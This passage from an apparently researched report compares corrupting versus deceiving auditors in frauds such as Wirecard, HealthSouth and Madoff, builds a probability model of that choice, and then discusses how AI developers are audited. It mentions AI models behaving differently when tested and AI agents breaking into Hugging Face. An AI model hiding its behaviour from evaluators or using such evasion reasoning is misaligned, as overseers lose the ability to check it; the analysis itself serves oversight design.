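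In Dubai, Bellenhaus helped supply the other half of the evidence. AWP's *Wirecard* (2026), a Swiss news agency's report on the trial, says he played a central role in building the network of sham firms through which Wirecard recorded its invented revenue. The judges have also shown the defendants sham contracts and forged account balances. As at McKesson, the fraudsters would have needed some of these documents even without an audit, in this case to deceive the company's lenders.

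After the money was supposedly moved to the Philippines in late 2019, the fraudsters also had help inside two banks, BDO and BPI. BDO said that a junior marketing officer had produced a false certificate, and BPI suspended an assistant manager whose signature was on another. Neither employee needed to be able to change the bank's real records, because the documents only had to reach the auditors and look genuine. The Manila lawyer who was supposedly the new trustee denied taking part in a fraud.

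Nobody has publicly shown that anyone at EY helped make this evidence. The evidence was meant to satisfy auditors, which fits EY's claim that Wirecard deceived it. But EY had also received warnings that something was wrong.

### The warning from inside EY in 2016

In 2015 Wirecard agreed to buy a group of Indian payment companies for more than €300 million from a Mauritius fund that had bought them shortly before for much less. According to the Financial Times, a whistleblower at EY alleged in 2016 that senior Wirecard managers had a hidden interest in the fund. The whistleblower also said that a Wirecard manager in India had offered an EY auditor money to approve inflated sales figures.

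If that is true, someone at Wirecard tried to corrupt an auditor, but the attempt failed and others at EY learned of it. EY still gave Wirecard clean opinions for three more years, so a fraud can stay hidden even after an auditor reports such an offer.

The inquiry that followed was not independent of Wirecard, which employed the people under suspicion and could end it. In September 2016, Wirecard hired EY's own forensic staff to investigate the Indian purchase under the name "Projekt Ring". In 2018, Wirecard's management board prompted them to stop before they had finished. This history comes from the Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil III ZR 438/23* (2025), a judgment by Germany's highest civil court.

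On March 16, 2017, EY told Wirecard that it had not seen adequate proof of some revenue recorded in 2015 and 2016, and that it might have to qualify its opinion on the 2016 accounts. It repeated the warning on March 29, but gave an unqualified opinion on April 5.

Bloomberg's *EY's Wirecard Audits Faulted by German Parliament Investigator* (2021) cites a person familiar with a confidential parliamentary report, who said the 2016 audit had raised about 20 issues, some with a substantial effect on the accounts. EY signed off after Wirecard's board supplied late answers, and did not insist on documents to prove them.

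Corrupted auditors would have had little reason to threaten their client twice. The threats suggest that the auditors did not know the truth and at first wanted to find out. Their retreat looks more like wilful blindness, because they had identified the missing proof themselves and then accepted the word of the managers whose figures they doubted. But they may have believed the managers' answers, and their doubts about certain sales did not necessarily extend to the trustee's cash.

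### Newspaper reports and the 2018 audit

In January 2019 the Financial Times reported that staff in Wirecard's Singapore office were suspected of using forged contracts. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, responded by temporarily banning bets against Wirecard's shares. Insurance Journal reports that the ban made the company's claim that speculators were manipulating its share price more credible.

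EY put more people and hours into the audit for 2018. Orth said EY's review found wrongdoing only in Singapore and no evidence against top managers in Germany. The firm added a passage about Singapore to its opinion, which he called a very unusual step and a public signal of EY's concern. But EY still gave an unqualified opinion, and its extra work did not include asking OCBC what was in the accounts.

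That October, the Financial Times published internal documents listing 34 clients whose payments Al Alam had supposedly handled. When the newspaper called clients on the list, as anyone who had it could have done, 15 said they had never heard of Al Alam. Wirecard denied the allegations, but under pressure from investors it hired KPMG, a rival of EY, for a special examination.

### KPMG asks for the underlying records

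KPMG started work at the end of October 2019 and reported on April 27, 2020. It could not establish that the partner business had produced the revenue Wirecard recorded from 2016 to 2018, or confirm that the trustee accounts held about €1 billion in cash. The partner firms did not cooperate fully, the Singapore trustee had ended its relationship with Wirecard, and the documents KPMG received were not enough to trace the money to a bank.

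KPMG said that it lacked the evidence to decide whether the revenue was real. Wirecard's managers presented this as a vindication because KPMG had not found proof of fraud, but a lack of such proof is not enough for a clean opinion.

The comparison with KPMG is damaging for EY, but it is not quite fair. KPMG knew what the newspaper had alleged and its job was to test those claims, while an ordinary audit covers the whole company on a deadline. But KPMG needed no special powers to see that the evidence was weak. It read many of the same documents as EY and did not accept them as proof.

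### June 2020: the demand for a real payment

Orth said the "fire alarm" went off for him in early 2020, when EY learned that the trustee accounts had moved from Singapore to the Philippines. EY's staff interviewed Wirecard managers in Manila and business partners in Dubai. They also received statements from two Philippine banks saying the accounts were real.

This time EY told Wirecard to transfer €440 million out of the accounts in four instalments, which would be harder to fake than a letter. To make the transfers without the trustee's money, the fraudsters would have had to find €110 million for an average instalment, and more if they could not secretly send the first one back and reuse it. Wirecard gave various reasons for delay, and the money never arrived.

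EY then spoke to senior managers at the banks, who said the certificates were "spurious". By Orth's account, EY told BaFin and Wirecard's supervisory board on June 15. The board's chairman, Thomas Eichelmann, asked several times whether the facts were true and said they would "pull the plug" on the company.

On June 18, Wirecard announced that EY could not confirm the €1.9 billion, and its share price collapsed. Its chief executive, Markus Braun, resigned the next day. EY refused to give an opinion on the 2019 accounts, talks with lenders over a credit facility failed, and Wirecard could no longer pay for its operations.

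### What a deceived auditor does on learning the truth

In June 2020, EY passed the banks' replies to the regulator and the supervisory board. A corrupt auditor would have had strong reason to hide them, so this is good evidence that the people then in charge of the audit had not joined the fraud. It is weaker evidence about the people who signed earlier opinions, because KPMG's report had by then made another clean opinion very dangerous for EY.

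The forged certificates could no longer hide the fraud once EY had asked for a transfer and spoken to the right people at the banks. EY could then report the fraud without confessing to a crime of its own.

The fraud had lasted for years by the time EY refused to approve Wirecard's accounts, and journalists had put the first decisive pressure on the company. EY's refusal ended the fraud quickly because Wirecard depended partly on bank loans and its lenders wanted audited accounts.

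### The parliamentary investigation

The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, set up a committee to find out how the fraud had gone unnoticed. The committee appointed Martin Wambach, of the accounting firm Rödl & Partner, to examine EY's work. His team went through 90 gigabytes of EY's data, including working papers and 40,000 emails. His report is therefore better evidence than most criticism of auditors, which relies on what a company has published. His firm did compete with EY, though it was much smaller.

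Wambach found serious shortcomings in EY's audits for 2014 to 2016. The auditors missed signs of fraud, did not fully apply professional guidelines, and accepted spoken assurances from managers on important questions. Bloomberg's source counted about 11 occasions when EY failed to take steps that might have uncovered the fraud. EY's evidence came mostly from Wirecard itself rather than from neutral outsiders such as banks.

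A supplement on the 2018 audit was harsher. Wirecard's data were not detailed enough to check individual payments through the partners, so EY had verified the revenue only indirectly, through the letters from the partners and the trustee. Inconsistencies in those letters could have alerted EY. Wambach also thought EY should have examined the payment systems of Senjo and Al Alam. A partner with no business would have struggled to show an auditor a working system with genuine payments, though it might have staged one.

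In its final report in June 2021, the committee described serious failures and said it could not understand how EY had been able to give an unqualified opinion for 2016 on the documents it had. Cansel Kiziltepe, a Social Democrat on the committee, said that EY "could and should have noticed" the fraud. She had a motive to blame EY, because she was also defending her party's finance minister, Olaf Scholz, against the charge that his ministry had supervised BaFin badly. Wambach did not have that motive, and his findings also support her claim.

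EY has maintained that its auditors worked "professionally, to the best of their knowledge and in good faith". Most of what Wambach found is compatible with good faith. He criticized the auditors for checks they didn't make and answers they shouldn't have accepted, and the public accounts of his work don't describe any email in which an auditor admits knowing the cash was missing.

### The regulator's sanctions

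Germany's audit regulator, APAS, reported its suspicions about EY's auditors to prosecutors in 2020. In April 2023 it finished its own disciplinary case, finding that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest. It also fined five auditors between €23,000 and €300,000.

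The ban hurt EY more than the fine did, although the firm could keep its existing listed clients. The sanctions show that EY was not a blameless victim of perfect forgeries, but they don't establish whether its auditors were careless or chose not to look.

### The trial of Wirecard's managers

The criminal trial of Braun, Bellenhaus and Wirecard's former chief accountant began in Munich in December 2022. The parties agree that the accounts were false but dispute who falsified them. Braun says he believed the missing billions existed and that the real culprits, including Jan Marsalek, the board member who fled in 2020, diverted genuine profits. He points out that he had invested most of his fortune in Wirecard shares. The chief accountant also denies taking part.

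The judges have said repeatedly that they do not believe Braun. But no document has yet proved his involvement beyond doubt, and the chat messages on his phone were missing when he handed it to prosecutors. As of December 3, 2026, the court planned to give its verdict on January 14, 2027, though AWP warned that it could be delayed.

The verdict may settle how many people at the top of Wirecard knew of the fraud. It will reveal less about EY, whose auditors are not on trial. Munich prosecutors opened an inquiry into EY auditors after APAS reported its suspicions, but they appear not to have charged any of them.

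### Whether investors must prove intent

The investors have turned to EY partly because it is solvent and Wirecard has little left. Fiedler (2025) reports in *BGH* that about 50,000 shareholders claimed €8.5 billion from Wirecard's insolvent estate of €650 million. In November 2025 the Bundesgerichtshof ruled that they could not claim alongside ordinary creditors.

Many investors had hoped to use a model case, in which one court settles the questions common to thousands of lawsuits. Bavaria's highest civil court removed the claims against EY from the model case in February 2025. BayObLG's *Verfahren nach dem Kapitalanleger-Musterverfahrensgesetz wegen möglicher Verletzung von fehlerhaften Kapitalmarktinformationen* (2025) explains that, under the law that applied until July 2024, such a case could cover only false information given to the capital market. Wirecard had published the accounts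 with EY's opinion attached, so EY had not itself informed the market.

The model claimant and 1,076 other investors appealed, and in October 2026 it became known that the Bundesgerichtshof had rejected all the appeals (case III ZB 7/25). Investors can still sue EY individually for breaching its duties as an auditor (dpa-AFX, *Wirecard-Skandal*). But Radomsky judged in *Dämpfer für Wirecard-Aktionäre* that this ruling and another within a few days had greatly reduced their hopes of compensation.

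The investors' lawyers disagree. In Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach's *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026), they welcome the ruling because Munich courts can now resume the lawsuits that were waiting for the model case. Investors who had only registered a claim have three months to file their own suit.

In the same statement, the lawyers say the Bundesgerichtshof indicated that EY is liable to investors only if it intentionally harmed them in a way that offends good morals, a specific ground for damages in German law. This is one side's account, and the court's own wording may be narrower. The lawyers say the evidence against EY is overwhelming and meets this test.

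An auditor can have the required intent without wanting investors to lose money. In earlier cases, German courts have held auditors liable for certifying accounts recklessly, without a proper basis, while accepting that someone might suffer a loss. Investors might therefore win against a wilfully blind auditor as well as a corrupted one. They would probably lose against auditors who honestly believed the trustee's letters, even if those auditors did their work badly.

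Lenders can sue EY separately. *Zum Anwendungsbereich des KapMuG* (2026), a summary by the law firm Glade Michel Wirtz, describes a February 2026 ruling that let a bank continue its suit without waiting for the model case, because the bank had lent Wirecard money rather than invested in its shares.

Jaffé, the administrator, has sued EY in Stuttgart for €1.5 billion on behalf of the insolvent company, and the case does not appear to have reached a judgment. He too has reason to allege more than carelessness, because nearly all of that money depends on what the auditors knew. For audits in those years, German law capped a negligent auditor's liability to a listed client at €4 million per audit but set no cap for intentional breaches.

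Jaffé also won access to evidence that could help answer that question. In December 2025, the Bundesgerichtshof ruled that EY must let him inspect its files on the 2016 to 2019 audits and on Projekt Ring, the inquiry that Wirecard's board had stopped, and tell him what they contain. The court also ordered EY to answer a list of questions about the 2016 audit, but rejected his claims to the files for 2014 and 2015.

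## How often auditors join in, and how many helpers deception takes

Enron and Wirecard became famous because they were so large, so they are a poor guide to what auditors usually do. Researchers have also studied hundreds of lesser-known frauds. American regulators accused auditors of taking part in only a small minority of these, but auditors seldom exposed them.

### How often regulators accuse auditors of fraud

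Two of the most detailed counts come from COSO, the group of American accounting and finance associations that sponsored the Treadway Commission. Both are titled *Fraudulent Financial Reporting*. Beasley, Carcello and Hermanson (1999) read more than 800 releases from 1987 to 1997 in which the SEC described its accounting cases. They found nearly 300 companies the SEC had accused of accounting fraud and examined about 200, chosen at random. Beasley, Carcello and colleagues (2010) did the same for 1998 to 2007, but examined all 347 companies they found.

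In the first period, the SEC named an auditor in 56 of 195 cases, or 29 percent. It accused the auditor of fraud, or of helping with it, in 30 cases and of a substandard audit in the other 26. In the second period, it named auditors in 78 of 347 cases, or 22 percent. Five of those cases involved two audit firms, so it named 83 firms in all. It charged 32 of them with breaking the antifraud rules and 51 with lesser breaches, mostly poor audit work. The SEC therefore accused auditors of fraud in about 15 percent of the earlier cases and at most 9 percent of the later ones.

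Most of these accusations were against small audit firms. In the first period, the largest international firms audited 56 percent of the fraudulent companies, but 29 of the 30 auditors accused of fraud came from other firms. In the second period, firms outside the eight biggest national ones audited about 15 percent of the fraudulent companies but made up 21 of the 32 firms charged with fraud. A fraudster has fewer people to win over at a small firm, but small firms may also be easier to prosecute because they have weaker lawyers.

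The 2010 study also compared the fraudulent companies with similar companies that had no known fraud. About 26 percent of the fraudulent companies changed auditors shortly before or during the fraud, compared with 12 percent of the others. Some of the fraudulent companies may have wanted an auditor who would cooperate, and others one who didn't know the business well enough to spot the fraud. Some auditors may also have left because they were suspicious. Most of the fraudulent companies that switched moved from one national firm to another, so few left a large firm for a more pliable small one.

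Some companies in the first study deceived their auditors by faking confirmations or persuading outsiders to change their replies. A few avoided having to deceive a real auditor by forging the audit opinion or hiring an "auditor" who was not a qualified accountant.

### Why the true share is uncertain

These percentages cover only frauds that the SEC found and chose to pursue. If corrupted auditors help frauds stay hidden, the percentages will be too low. Suppose there are 100 frauds with corrupted auditors and 300 without. If the SEC finds 20 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second, it will have 20 cases with a corrupted auditor and 120 without. Corrupted auditors would then appear in 14 percent of its cases, although they took part in 25 percent of the frauds. The percentages could also be too high, because a corrupted auditor is one more person who might confess.

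The SEC also has limited staff and tends to bring cases it expects to win. Like private claimants, it may allege only poor work when it suspects something worse. Most of the people and companies it named settled without admitting or denying the charges, so no court decided what they knew.

The SEC can charge an auditor with fraud for recklessness, as it later did with Andersen's David Duncan, so a fraud charge doesn't necessarily mean that it thought the auditor knew. Some of the auditors charged with fraud were probably corrupted and others wilfully blind. The auditors whom the SEC never named were not necessarily deceived, because it may have lacked evidence against them.

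The SEC named company executives much more often than auditors. It named the chief executive, the finance chief or both in 83 percent of cases in the first period and 89 percent in the second. The gap is wide, even allowing for the fact that executives sign the accounts and are easier to connect to a fraud. If most of these frauds had needed a corrupted auditor, the SEC would have had to miss or spare the great majority of those auditors.

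The typical company in these studies was also far smaller than Enron or Wirecard. Median assets were $16 million in the first study and just under $100 million in the second. The largest frauds might depend on auditors more often, but the studies contain too few of them to tell.

### How often auditors expose fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It concluded that employees, journalists and industry regulators played a larger part in exposing fraud than investors, the SEC and auditors. In the version published in 2010, auditors exposed about a tenth of the cases. People were more likely to expose a fraud if they had inside information or stood to earn a reward. Concern for reputation seemed to be a weak motive, except for journalists covering large cases, which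 counts against the theory that auditors will protect investors to protect their own reputations.

A study of exposed frauds cannot show how many stayed hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that number using the collapse of Arthur Andersen. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001, and those companies soon had to find new auditors. The new auditors, journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) all had good reason to be suspicious. The study looked only at frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, when nobody could have anticipated this scrutiny.

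Their method compares how often fraud was exposed at former Andersen clients and at other companies. Suppose fraud is exposed at 10 in every 1,000 former Andersen clients but 3 in every 1,000 other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny of former Andersen clients exposed all of the fraud there, then normal scrutiny exposes 3 frauds out of 10.

The first assumption looks reasonable, because Andersen's clients were not significantly worse than other companies on any of eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting from 1998 to 2000. The second is doubtful, because some frauds probably stayed hidden despite the extra scrutiny. About a quarter of the former clients kept their old audit partner, who moved to the new firm with them. If the extra scrutiny missed some frauds, normal scrutiny catches a smaller share than the method estimates, so the estimate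 is a maximum.

Dyck and colleagues estimated that normal scrutiny exposes about a third of frauds (range 24 to 45 percent). The figure was 29 percent for frauds that came to light through an auditor. They also estimated that about 10 percent of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year. These estimates all concern alleged fraud, because the companies settled before any court ruled on intent.

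The 29 percent figure is evidence that auditors miss many frauds that more suspicious auditors would catch. Any forgeries at those companies were not good enough to withstand a determined search, which fits the view that many auditors fail to look. However, the new auditors had the advantage of having no earlier clean opinions of their own to defend.

The newest large survey, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, found that auditors played an even smaller role in detecting fraud. It covers 2,402 cases that the association's members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. External audits first detected about 2 percent of them, while tips exposed 43 percent. Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, so their tips exposed roughly a quarter of the frauds.

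Most of these cases were thefts from an employer, with a median loss of $104,000. An auditor looking for material errors in a large company's accounts has no reason to find a theft that small. Only 6 percent of the cases involved false financial statements. The frauds that external auditors found were about three times as large as the typical case. For frauds at large listed companies, a tenth is therefore a better estimate than 2 percent of the share that auditors find. But the survey supports the earlier finding about employees, which suggests that a fraud is more likely to be exposed if many people have to know about it.

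### HealthSouth: more accountants to make smaller entries

HealthSouth, an American operator of rehabilitation hospitals, added about $2.7 billion of false profit to its accounts between 1996 and 2002. Each quarter, its senior finance staff compared the real results with what investors expected and told the accountants how much to add.

The accountants knew roughly what their auditor, Ernst & Young, would check. A former bookkeeper, Michael Vines, testified in 2003 that his colleagues moved ordinary expenses into asset accounts in amounts between $500 and $4,999, because the auditors examined items of $5,000 or more. Moving an expense this way raises profit because the company no longer subtracts the whole cost from that year's income. Staff also created false documents in case the auditors asked for proof.

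Fifteen former executives and employees pleaded guilty, including all five former finance chiefs. A jury convicted a sixteenth person, and another jury acquitted the chief executive, Richard Scrushy. Prosecutors did not charge anyone at Ernst & Young.

Not all 16 people were involved because of the audit. Even without an audit, somebody would have had to choose the false profit figure and put it into the accounts. A finance chief and a senior accountant could have done that with a few large entries each quarter. The fraud involved five finance chiefs largely because it lasted so long, and whenever one left, the next had to join in or expose it.

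The audit made a few large entries too dangerous, so HealthSouth needed thousands of small ones, and people to record them and produce false invoices. At least four of those who pleaded guilty were accounting staff below the senior executives. The fraud probably needed them mainly because of the audit, but this is uncertain, because very large unexplained entries might also have alarmed colleagues who weren't involved.

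These extra people made the fraud more likely to be exposed. After leaving HealthSouth, Vines, who had seen the entries but was not an organiser, wrote to Ernst & Young about suspicious accounts. The auditors asked HealthSouth about them and accepted its explanation. The fraud, which the auditors had missed for years, collapsed in March 2003 after Weston Smith, one of the five finance chiefs and a recruit to the scheme, went to the authorities.

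### Madoff: one corrupted auditor and many false records

Bernard Madoff's New York firm told clients it was investing their money in shares, but it paid earlier clients with money from later ones. When the scheme collapsed in December 2008, clients' statements totaled about $65 billion, most of which did not exist.

Staff under Frank DiPascali, one of Madoff's deputies, used past share prices to invent trades that would have made the profits Madoff wanted, and printed them on the clients' statements. Fifteen people, including Madoff, pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial.

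Madoff's auditor was David Friehling, the only active accountant at a tiny firm outside New York. According to the SEC, Madoff paid the firm between $12,000 and $14,500 a month. Friehling told the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, that he did no audits, which exempted him from review by other accountants. In 2009 he pleaded guilty to fraud and admitted that he had not properly audited Madoff's business.

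He denied knowing that the whole business was a fraud, and he had invested his own family's money with Madoff. But he knew he was certifying audits he had not done. Like the pollution auditors in Gujarat, he was a recruit, even if he did not know how much he was helping to hide.

Madoff had corrupted Friehling but still had to deceive other people. SEC examiners visited the firm, and some large clients sent their own accountants. Madoff's staff faked records for these visitors, including reports from the central depository that holds shares for American brokers. DiPascali testified that they once cooled a freshly printed ledger in a refrigerator and threw it around the office to make it look used. Two programmers, whom a jury convicted in 2014, wrote software that produced many of the fake records.

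Most of these helpers would have been needed even without an audit, because thousands of clients expected regular statements showing trades. The same staff and software could then produce extra records for inspectors. The audit itself added one helper, Friehling. The other inspections added work but perhaps no more people, although the programmers might have had a smaller part without those inspections.

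Madoff had a good reason to corrupt his auditor, Friehling, instead of deceiving him. An honest auditor could have asked the depository directly how many shares the firm held, and Madoff had nobody there to give a false answer. Wirecard's managers, by contrast, had a trustee in Singapore who would vouch for their missing money. Friehling also worked almost alone, so Madoff had only one auditor to recruit, with no reviewing partner or curious junior staff.

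### A simple model of the fraudster's choice

The following model is original to this report, and its values are invented. A fraudster needs clean audit opinions for T years and can either corrupt the auditors or deceive them. The model counts only the people the fraudster needs because of the audit, since anyone the fraud would need anyway adds the same risk to both plans.

To corrupt the audit, the fraudster has to recruit k people at the audit firm. Each person approached has a chance p of exposing the scheme. If their decisions are independent, the plan succeeds with probability

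(1 − p)^k

To deceive the auditors, the fraudster needs m helpers, each with the same chance p of exposing the scheme. The audit then has a chance h of exposing it each year. The plan succeeds with probability

(1 − p)^m × (1 − h)^T

Suppose each person involved has a 10 percent chance of exposing the scheme (p = 0.1). Corrupting the audit takes four people (k = 4), who might be the lead partner, the reviewing partner, the manager and the junior auditor who checks the cash. Deceiving it takes two helpers (m = 2), such as a bank clerk and a forger. Corruption then succeeds with probability 0.9^4, or about 66 percent. Deception has a 0.9^2, or 81 percent, chance of getting past the helpers, but it also has to survive an audit every year. If each audit has a 3 percent chance of exposing the fraud, deception has about a 70 percent chance of lasting five years. If each audit has a 10 percent chance,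 this falls to 48 percent, and the fraudster would do better to corrupt the auditors.

The two plans are equally good when

h = 1 − (1 − p)^((k − m)/T)

With the values above, deception is the better choice as long as h stays below these limits:

| How long the fraud must last | Highest yearly chance of detection at which deception is still better |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 34% |
| 1 year | 19% |
| 2 years | 10% |
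| 5 years | 4% |
| 10 years | 2% |

The limit falls with time because, in this model, the fraudster takes the risk of recruiting only once but faces an audit every year. Deception therefore looks best for someone who needs to fool the auditor only briefly, as a person seizing power might.

The number of auditors to corrupt matters just as much. With an auditor like Friehling, k is 1, and corruption succeeds 90 percent of the time. Deception with two helpers succeeds at most 81 percent of the time, even if the audit never catches anything. This may partly explain why the SEC accused small audit firms of fraud so much more often than large ones.

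### What the evidence suggests about the yearly risk

Nobody has measured h directly, but the studies allow a rough guess. The highest plausible figure comes from the Andersen research, in which auditors exposed at most 29 percent of frauds in normal times. The median fraud in the 2010 COSO study lasted 24 months. If auditors catch 29 percent of frauds over two years, their chance of catching a given fraud each year is about 16 percent.

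Combining two other results gives a lower figure. If about a third of frauds come to light, and auditors expose about a tenth of those, auditors expose about 3 percent of all frauds, or less than 2 percent a year over two years.

The 4 percent limit for a five-year fraud lies between these two figures, so the evidence does not show which plan is better for a fraud that must last that long. For a six-month fraud, even the higher figure is less than half the 34 percent limit, so deception is clearly better if the other values are about right. Both figures are averages over careful and careless frauds. An auditor who demands a real transfer of money, as EY finally did at Wirecard, has a much better chance of catching a fraud built on fictitious cash.

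### What the model leaves out

The model treats everyone as equally likely to expose the scheme, but an audit partner has a well-paid career to lose and may be more dangerous to approach than a bank clerk. If each auditor has a 20 percent chance of exposing the scheme and each helper still has 10 percent, corruption succeeds only 41 percent of the time, and the limit for a five-year fraud rises from about 4 to 13 percent. A fraudster can lower the risk by choosing people carefully and testing them with small favours first. People's decisions also depend on each other. A junior auditor may go along with the fraud because the partner already has.

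The model also assumes that people who agree to help never change their minds, but Weston Smith helped with the fraud at HealthSouth and later reported it. If each recruit has a 2 percent chance of confessing each year, corruption also becomes riskier over time, and its risk grows faster than that of deception because it involves four recruits instead of two. The limit for a five-year fraud then rises to about 8 percent.

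The model also leaves out the chance that someone outside a corrupted audit will discover it. A regulator may inspect the file, and the required change of lead partner brings in somebody new. Both make corruption less attractive for a long fraud. An auditor who overlooks warnings makes deception more attractive, because h falls without the fraudster having to recruit anybody.

The yearly risk also changes over time. It may fall as the auditors repeat the same checks and get used to the client, or rise if the fraud has to grow, as it did at Equity Funding. Audits mostly happen once a year, so a six-month scheme might face one full audit or none, depending on when it begins.

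The model also compares only the chances of success, leaving out the cost of bribes, the punishment if the scheme fails, and the damage a warning could do before anyone acts on it. It also leaves out colleagues who know about the fraud but don't help with it, like Vines at HealthSouth. Larger deceptions tend to create more such colleagues, and employees' tips reveal far more frauds than external audits do.

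A fraudster can also combine the two plans. Suppose they corrupt only the lead partner and use one helper to deceive the rest of the audit team. If the partner steers his colleagues away from the fraud, the yearly chance of detection might fall from 3 percent to 1 percent. The scheme would then have about a 77 percent chance of lasting five years, compared with 70 percent for deception alone and 66 percent for corrupting all four auditors. Equity Funding and Parmalat used this combination.

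## What could be hidden from auditors of AI developers

An auditor of an AI developer would have to find out which AI models the company has, what they can do, who uses them and whether the safeguards work. Some of this is harder to check than a bank balance, because often no outsider keeps a record of it. An AI model may also behave differently when someone tests it.

### Who assesses AI developers

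Most outside assessment of AI developers is voluntary. A few small specialist groups, most of them nonprofits, do much of it. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models before and after release. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer does, and that developers had a large say in what evaluators tested, when they tested it and what they published.

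Voluntary tests can find real faults. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI's staff combined them with another attack and could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI wanted to find such faults and gave CAISI early access to the product, so this success does not show that an evaluator could find something a developer was trying to hide.

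Some evaluators got much deeper access in late 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and in September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will concentrate on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish its findings.

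*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms under which Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

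These terms make it hard for OpenAI to suppress a finding without anyone noticing. But Apollo will see only selected models and training records. If OpenAI selects them, Apollo is in a weaker position than a financial auditor, who chooses which bank balances to confirm.

Nobody has settled who should pay for this work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need a viable business model. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. A listed company must announce when it dismisses its auditor, but where assessment is voluntary, a developer can stop inviting a critical evaluator without having to announce it.

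Employees may be reluctant to talk to evaluators. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three people for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators could lose employees as a source, and employees have exposed far more frauds than external audits have.

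### The first legal duty to have an audit

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement starts in 2028 and applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10^26 calculations. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, compares the law with those in California and New York, which don't require audits.

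Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer must hire an auditor each year and give it all "reasonably necessary" material. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, though these hardly exist yet for AI. A financial auditor must reach reasonable assurance, but the Act sets no required level of confidence for an AI auditor.

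The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. This protects trade secrets, but it could leave the auditor with sparse working papers, which would make it harder for anyone to examine the audit later, as investigators examined EY's work at Wirecard.

The developer also controls much of what others read. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, it must publish a summary and a copy of the report, and it may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from that copy. It sends the state the same kind of redacted copy and keeps the full report. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

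The audit mostly checks whether the company has followed the law and its own published safety framework. But the law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the auditor must report on compliance with that rule. So an auditor who found an undisclosed dangerous model could not dismiss it as outside the audit if it posed a risk that the law covers.

### California, Europe and the White House accord

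A California law signed in September 2026, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets the state designate expert "independent verification organizations" to audit AI developers. These organizations may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess. The law expressly does not require developers to have an audit, and the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. But a court may consider an audit as evidence in a lawsuit over harm from AI, which gives developers some reason to buy one.

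Starting in 2029, a second law, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars unregistered people from auditing compliance with California's AI laws. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says that auditors may not assess their own earlier work, the way Arthur Andersen did when it approved Enron entities it had helped design. They must also keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Nine days after signing both laws, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the state to move some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

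The European Union's AI Act does not require an independent audit of the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 requires their developers to test the models and reduce serious risks. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 also agree to use outside evaluators, with exceptions, for instance if they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can request access to the source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses, whereas a private auditor can only report the refusal or resign.

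The US federal government relies on AI developers' promises. In September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, each company should have internal controls over its models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator to test them, and a committee of independent directors to read the results. The accord is not legally binding and names no auditors or technical standards. OpenAI says its agreements with the four evaluators support its commitments under the accord. In late November, Tam's *United States* reported that several bills in Congress would require independent audits but none had become law.

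### The four AI Assurance Levels

Requiring an audit does little if the auditor has too little access to find anything. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers could tell how much the auditor had taken on trust.

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Questions put to several versions of a model, plus a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Already possible |
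| AAL-2 | At least several months | Some of the models' internal workings, samples of logs and training data, records of computing power, staff interviews | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
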